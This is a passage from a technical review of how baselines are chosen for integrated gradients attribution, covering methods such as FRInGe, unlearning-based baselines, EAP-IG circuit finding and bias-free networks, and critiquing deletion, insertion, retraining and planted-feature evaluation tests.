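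Maximizing the entropy of the prediction doesn't identify a single baseline either. If the running example $F$ is the log-odds of a two-class classifier, both classes are equally likely wherever $F = 0$, so entropy is highest there. This includes every baseline of the form $(0,c)$, and these baselines give every possible division of the one unit of attribution, as shown earlier.

Martino and Tschiatschek accept that the reference is a prediction and not an input. Their method, FRInGe, starts at the image and looks for a path along which the network gradually becomes undecided:

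1. Plan a route from the current class probabilities to equal probabilities. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. With two classes, the halfway point between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 is about 0.82 for the likelier class.
2. Change the image in small steps so that the network's predictions follow this route. Each step balances progress along the route against the size of the change in the prediction and in the image. Further terms keep the changes smooth.
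3. Integrate the gradient of the class's logit along the series of images.

The arc comes from Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distance between probability distributions. Up to scale, it is the only such geometry that satisfies a natural invariance condition from statistics. This uniqueness applies only to the route through the predictions. Many series of images could follow that route, and the details of the second step determine which one the method finds.

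In the running example, changing the units of feature 2 leads the method to a different maximum-entropy endpoint and changes the attributions. With two classes and no smoothing terms, the method moves in the direction in which the log-odds fall fastest. Starting from $(1,1)$, this path ends at $(0, 0.71)$ and gives attributions of $(0.86, 0.14)$. If we record feature 2 in units half as large, the path ends at $(0, 0.94)$ in the original units and gives attributions of $(0.97, 0.03)$.

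Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output of a deep network. FRInGe doesn't need the search to reach its target exactly, because completeness holds relative to whatever image the search reaches. Martino and Tschiatschek separately check how close that image's prediction is to the target. The target can also be something other than equal probabilities. For example, a tie between two classes would be useful for explaining why a network chose "cat" over "dog".

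### Unlearning

Choi and colleagues define absence by what the model would predict if it had partly unlearned the image. Their method, UNI, first changes the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its loss on the image. It then searches for a slightly altered image for which the original network's output matches the changed network's output on the unaltered image. UNI uses this altered image as the baseline for ordinary IG.

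The method limits the size of the alteration to keep the path short. The gradient changes less along a short path, so the sum approximates the integral well with few steps, and Choi and colleagues use 15. They report that the baseline can erase or hide the image's important features, which is hard to reconcile with their default limit of 0.25 on the alteration's total length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has roughly 150,000 values, this limit allows a typical change of 0.0006 per value. A baseline this close to the image is more like an adversarial example, an image altered imperceptibly to mislead a network, than a picture with the object removed. It can show which pixels the network's confidence is most sensitive to near the original image, but IG was designed to answer a less local question.

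UNI can also violate two axioms. Linearity can fail because the baseline depends on the model. Implementation invariance can fail because the unlearning step changes the weights, and two networks with different weights can compute the same function before unlearning but different functions after it.

### Contrasting inputs

The baseline can also be another real input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Researchers routinely use such baselines to look for *circuits* in language models, which are small sets of components and connections that are enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and the feed-forward blocks between them.

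*Activation patching* tests a connection directly. It runs the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", then replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and measures how far the preference for "are" over "is" drops. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections, so testing them one at a time is slow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each signal by the gradient on the original prompt. Like any method that uses only the gradient at the input, it fails where the output has saturated.

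Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the remedy from IG. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big),$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' word embeddings, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Five steps were enough. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from EAP, though circuits chosen by activation patching sometimes beat both.

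The formula above does not guarantee completeness, although *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that recommends EAP-IG as its default, says the method satisfies it. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the signals inside the network generally do not. Suppose a hidden signal is $h = t^2$ when the embeddings have covered a fraction $t$ of the way, and the loss is $h^2$. The loss changes by 1, but the formula gives $1\cdot\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 2/3$. Interpolating the hidden signal directly, as Marks and colleagues do in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), gives $\int_0^1 2h\,dh = 1$. Hanna and colleagues found that this approach performs about as well as EAP-IG but takes longer, because the amount of computation grows with the number of layers.

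Inputs that match the baseline get no attribution, which is useful when the baseline is an altered prompt. Both prompts contain "on the cabinet", so the embeddings of these words do not change and the attributions show only the effect of singular versus plural. With a zero baseline, they would also include the effects of everything else the model does to produce English. Setting internal signals to zero can also push a model outside its normal range and break it, even when the zeroed component is unimportant.

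The drawback is that the result depends on how the prompt is altered. In one popular task, the prompt describes Mary and John going to a store and John then giving someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, whereas the baseline in the "keys" example favours the opposite answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the alteration replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

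MIB is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. It measures the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the difference is 4 for the full model, $-4$ with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f = 6/8 = 0.75$. When the replacements come from the altered prompt, the denominator is the same output difference that IG would divide. The benchmark repeats the measurement at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that no method gains from a convenient choice of size.

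On the MIB benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods were EAP with altered prompts and the version of EAP-IG that interpolates the inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries in a later competition on the benchmark improved results by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. But MIB fixes the altered prompt for every example, which is necessary for a fair comparison between methods, so the rankings hold only for those baselines.

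Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to avoid using an altered prompt. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, and look for directions that the gradients share. Across 12 tasks on two small language models, the method matched or beat EAP and related methods. On the task with Mary and John, its top-ten lists contained only attention heads from the known circuit. But they still measure a circuit's quality by replacing its signals with those from altered prompts.

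### Networks that make zero special

Instead of looking for a baseline that suits the network, one can design the network to suit a baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, do this for zero. A function is *homogeneous of degree $k$* if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Its partial derivatives then scale with $t^{k-1}$, so on the line from zero to $x$,

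$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\int_0^1 t^{k-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\,dt = \frac{1}{k}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The running example has degree 3. Its gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(2,1)$, and IG is a third of that, $(2/3,1/3)$. This is why the gradient and IG were proportional in the first section.

Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max or average pooling have degree 1 once we remove their bias terms. As earlier sections noted, IG from zero is then the gradient times the input, so a single gradient evaluation replaces the integral. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases:

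| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Gap between gradient times input and IG, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| The same gap without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The loss in accuracy is small, but Hesse and colleagues advise checking it for each new model. Speed matters most when attributions are used in training, for example to discourage a network from relying on the background of a photograph. In a test on medical survey data, expected gradients needed about 32 baselines per example to match the quality of the single gradient. Training ResNet-50 with that many baselines would take about 130 times as long.

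Removing the biases also makes all the logits 0 at the zero input. The classes are equally likely there, so the zero baseline is a maximum-entropy baseline. The shifting test from the previous section no longer works as a criticism, because it relies on adjusting the biases to compensate for a shift in the data. Without biases, such a shift produces a different model.

Zero can still be the wrong baseline for the user. A pixel with the value 0 still gets no attribution, and the network has to give every class the same score on an all-zero image, even if that image is a valid picture of a night sky. Feng and colleagues note that the shortcut does not extend to other baselines or to networks with biases. Their polynomial graph networks allow exact attributions from any baseline, using several gradient evaluations instead of one, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

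## Whether tests can choose between baselines

The arguments for each baseline in the previous section conflict, but an experiment might settle which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experimental tests of attribution methods, but later papers on attribution routinely report such tests. The tests can also compare baselines if we treat IG from each baseline as a separate method.

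### Deleting and restoring features

The most common test is *deletion*:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with an uninformative value and run the model. For images, the test usually replaces a batch of pixels at a time.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original input is left, recording the output after each step.
4. Compute the area under the curve of outputs. A low area is good, because it means that the output fell quickly.

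*Insertion* starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the original features, highest-ranked first, so a high area is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the $k$ most relevant features gives the same input as deleting all the others. Insertion is therefore deletion in the opposite order when both use the same replacement values, but in practice they often use different ones. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows a common convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

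Both tests use only the ranking, so they can't distinguish the attributions $(0.51, 0.49)$ from $(0.99, 0.01)$. They also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion rewards maps that spread importance widely, because these restore more secondary information early. The paper prefers deletion, whose first and most influential steps stay close to the original image. The results also depend on which output is tracked. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the logit instead of the probability, since a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

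### The replacement is a baseline

A deletion test has to replace each deleted feature with something, and that replacement defines absence just as IG's baseline does.

For a linear model we can work out exactly which ranking wins. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. With $n$ features, the first deletion affects all $n$ recorded outputs, the second affects $n-1$, and so on. If $u_k$ is the $k$th feature to go, the outputs sum to

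$$nF(x) - \sum_{k=1}^n (n-k+1)\,w_{u_k}(x_{u_k} - r_{u_k}) .$$

For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the deletion score is lowest when features are replaced with their values in $r$ in descending order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, the IG attribution of feature $i$ from baseline $r$. IG therefore gets the lowest possible score when its baseline matches the replacement, and IG from any other baseline can at best tie. The same holds for every model without interactions between features.

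Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use linear models to argue that the replacement decides which methods win. They prove that with zeros as the replacement, four methods are optimal:

- gradient times input;
- IG, which here has a zero baseline;
- occlusion, which measures the drop in output when a feature becomes zero;
- RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature.

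They also state that if the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each "deleted" feature, the optimal methods are instead the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. That second result has the order backwards. The noise raises each feature by $1/2$ on average, so the outputs stay lowest if the features with the *smallest* weights go first. Take $F = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input $(1, 0.6)$, where the output is 2.2:

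| What the test does to a "deleted" feature | Average outputs, feature 1 first | Average outputs, feature 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 1.2, then 0 | 1.0, then 0 | Feature 2 first |
| Replaces it with uniform noise | 1.7, then 1.5 | 2.0, then 1.5 | Feature 1 first |
| Adds uniform noise to it | 2.7, then 3.7 | 3.2, then 3.7 | Feature 1 first |

The gradient $(1, 2)$ ranks feature 2 first and loses in both noise rows. But the broader conclusion of Picard and colleagues still holds, because the best order changes with the replacement. IG from zero gives $(1, 1.2)$ and wins the first row, while IG from a mid-grey baseline of $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives $(0.5, 0.2)$ and wins the second.

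When features interact, IG with a baseline that matches the test's replacement values is no longer guaranteed the best score. In the running example $F = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, suppose the replacement values are $(0, c)$. Deleting feature 1 first gives outputs of 0 and 0, and deleting feature 2 first gives $c$ and 0. Deleting feature 2 first therefore scores better whenever $c$ is negative. IG from $(0,c)$ ranks feature 1 higher as long as $c$ is above $-1/2$, so at $c = -1/4$ its ranking gets the worse score even though its baseline matches.

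The Shapley value from $(0,c)$ is $\left(\tfrac{1+c}{2}, \tfrac{1-c}{2}\right)$, which always gives the winning order. The same holds for any model with two features, because deletion and the Shapley value both use only the model's outputs at the corners of the box between the replacement values and the input. IG also depends on the model's behavior between the corners, which does not affect the test. With three or more features, the Shapley value can fail to give the winning order, as the three-player game in an earlier section implies.

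*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found signs of this circularity in 2020. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean value or their blurred counterparts. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well overall. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test blurred the pixels. The article raises the question of whether a uniform noise baseline would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise. For linear models, the formula above implies that it would.

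Neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a deleted pixel contained, so the article also reports a test that removes a whole box around each map's centre of mass. In that test, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The random map's centre lies near the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

Deletion is still useful when a user cares about one particular alternative, such as a patient with average blood pressure. Replacing features with their values from that alternative tests whether the ranking predicts the effect of switching to it. But the user has already chosen the baseline by picking the alternative, so the test doesn't help choose one.

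### Results on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues also scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 11 different replacements. These included black, average colours, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement under deletion but was much more stable under insertion. On a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and the insertion rankings were slightly unstable too.

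The insertion test's ranking of methods may be stable because every version of the test rewards the same irrelevant skill. Insertion begins with an image containing only replacement values, so the researchers think it mainly rewards methods that make the image recognizable again in as few steps as possible. They measured an image's unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from familiar ones.

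The aim is a replacement that removes information without making the image unfamiliar to the model, but none of the usual replacements did both. ResNet50 assigned some of the replacement images to a class with high confidence, although they look empty to a person.

Their remedy is to compute a replacement image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer's output depends only on its biases. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases. The resulting images differ greatly from one network to another. These images removed information better than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data.

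This improves the test, but the test is still circular because the computed image is a baseline, and at least in a linear model, IG from that image would score best. The search may also stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Two networks can compute the same function with different second-to-last layers, so the test could rank methods differently for them even though implementation invariance requires both networks to have the same attributions.

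In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead fill the deleted regions with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so that every test image looks realistic. Picard and colleagues object to this approach with a well-known example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a correct attribution map leads the test to delete the snow, the generator puts it back because the rest of the image still suggests a snowy scene. The classifier's output barely falls, and the correct map gets a bad score.

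Møller and colleagues offer some evidence that rankings can survive a change of replacement. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, they subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area and repeated the test with three replacements:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The order of the methods never changes, but this is an easy case. Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, is a network trained to produce rankings that score well on insertion and deletion, and its training used all three replacements. The gaps between these methods are also much larger than one would expect between two sensible baselines for IG.

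### A stable score under three baselines

The comparisons so far varied the replacement used in the test. Kim and colleagues instead varied the attribution method's baseline, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 classifier. They scored the results with DiffID, which *Local Path Integration for Attribution* introduced in 2023. DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a high value means the output rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are restored and falls quickly when they are removed.

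| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method, Spectral IG, which introduces the largest components of the image first, is robust to the baseline. It has the highest average and the smallest range across baselines. But the comparison between methods in their table also depends on the baseline. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with the zero baseline but by only 0.010 with the blurred one, and Guided IG does best with the mean baseline. For IG with a zero baseline, switching to the blurred baseline helps nearly as much as switching to Spectral IG.

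The test does not establish that blurred baselines are best for IG. Kim and colleagues do not say what replaced the deleted pixels, and blurred replacements would give a blurred baseline an advantage.

Subtracting the two areas is meant to cancel the effect of showing the network unnatural images. If both curves use the same replacement, the subtraction cancels any effect that depends only on how many pixels the test has replaced, but not effects that depend on which pixels, because insertion and deletion replace different ones. Picard and colleagues tested the same difference, under the name "symmetric relevance gain", with ten replacements and found it as unstable as its two parts.

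The range can be small even when the attributions are wrong or change with the baseline. An edge detector does not use the baseline, so its range is zero. In the running example, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0,-1)$ reverses IG's ranking. But if the test replaces deleted features with 0, the output is 0 once either feature is deleted, so both rankings get the same DiffID and the range is again zero.

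The ranking of methods can also depend on the test. ROAD is a variant of deletion designed to prevent the network from recognizing an object by the outline of the deleted region. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that SAMP ranked third of ten methods by DiffID but eighth by ROAD. SAMP builds its paths by removing and inserting influential pixels, much as the deletion and insertion tests do, which may explain why it does better on DiffID. Spectral IG came first on both tests, which makes its lead more convincing.

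### Retraining and randomization

Hooker and colleagues proposed dealing with unnatural test images by training a new network on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The new network learns that the replacement value means nothing, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Kim and colleagues ran a version of this test on small CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest reduced accuracy to about 30%, lower than for any other method they tried.

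Retraining produces a different network from the one whose output we wanted to explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with two nearly identical features, where the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives that feature all the credit. After we delete it and retrain, the new network uses the other feature and remains accurate, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Retraining shows which features carry information that the rest of the data can't replace, whereas IG describes how a particular function uses its inputs.

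*Parameter randomization* replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they probably reflect the image more than the network. Across four classifiers, Møller and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was 0.016 for IG and 0.051 for Ra-NEM, so both methods pass easily.

The test can expose an attribution method that acts like an edge detector, but passing it shows little, since a method that outputs random numbers would pass too. It is also a poor way to choose a baseline, because integrated gradients (IG) could pass with both a black baseline and a white one even when the two give different attributions.

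A correct attribution can even fail a test that compares a trained network with an untrained one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits with noise scattered over them, where the brightness of the noise encoded the digit. The network was over 99% accurate, but its expected gradients looked the same as those of an untrained network that did no better than guessing. The trained network relied on noise spread across the image, so a scattered map was correct.

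### Planted features

These altered digits suggest another kind of test, in which we plant a feature that the network is bound to use, so we know in advance what an attribution should highlight.

The same article has a second set of altered digits, in which a patch in the top left corner reveals the label. Its brightness is $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so it is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was again over 99% accurate. An edge detector with some smoothing traced the digit, as most people would expect of a good explanation. Expected gradients highlighted the corner instead. This looks wrong but is correct, because removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

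This is a strong argument against judging maps by eye, and it also applies to tests that compare maps with outlines of the object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tries to avoid the problem with artificial images of six kinds of shape, some very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background does not help identify the shape, so the study counts any attribution outside the shape as an error.

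Even here the known answer is only approximate. A network may detect a shape by the difference in brightness between pixels just inside and just outside its edge. For a model like $x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}}$, IG correctly gives credit to both pixels if they differ from the baseline, but the test would count the credit given to $x_{\text{out}}$ as an error.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and a third set had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

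They then measured the importance that five attribution methods, including IG, assigned to the watermark area, as a ratio to the average for the whole image. The ratio was about two when the test image had a watermark and about one when it didn't. For IG, the presence of a watermark explained 64% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect what stands out in an image rather than what the network has learned.

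A further result suggests that the baseline has a large influence. New networks trained with the colour encoding inverted, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, were about as accurate as the originals. For IG, the effect reversed in the networks trained with watermarks, and the watermarked area received *less* importance than the same area without a watermark.

Clark and colleagues used each method's default settings and did not vary the baseline. If the default was zero, as it is in Captum, inverting the encoding changed the baseline from black to white. Pixels further from the baseline tend to get larger attributions, and the watermark brightens the pixels it covers. We would therefore expect the watermark to gain importance with the black baseline and lose it with the white one, whatever the network had learned.

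The summary measure also hides some of what the network learned, because it takes the absolute values of the attributions and divides by the average for the image, which discards their sign and overall size. For example, if the baseline is the same photograph without its watermark, the ratio is the same for every network, because all the attribution falls on the watermarked area. But the sum of the attributions should differ between a network that treats the watermark as evidence of a dog and one that does not.

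Their standard is also about the data, because they want attributions to pick out features statistically associated with the answer. They criticize deletion tests for rewarding methods that highlight other features. A network may use an uninformative watermark, like the second sensor in the earlier example, to correct the pixels underneath it. Crediting the watermark then describes the network correctly but could mislead someone searching for shortcuts.

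Planted features are good at revealing when a method misses something the network certainly uses, and sometimes they also reveal an unsuitable baseline. In the altered digits, the corner patch is black for every 0, so IG from a black baseline gives it no credit on those images, even though the network depends on it. IG from a white baseline likewise gives the patch no credit on the 9s, where it is white. Neither baseline suits an engineer who wants to know whether the network uses the patch. Features that the network ignores don't help in choosing a baseline, because IG gives them zero from every baseline.

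A planted feature also cannot determine how to divide the credit when features interact. Even though we know the function $x_1^2x_2$ exactly, its attributions at $(1,1)$ depend on the baseline. Higgs and colleagues faced the same problem with the Lorenz system, even though they had its exact equations.
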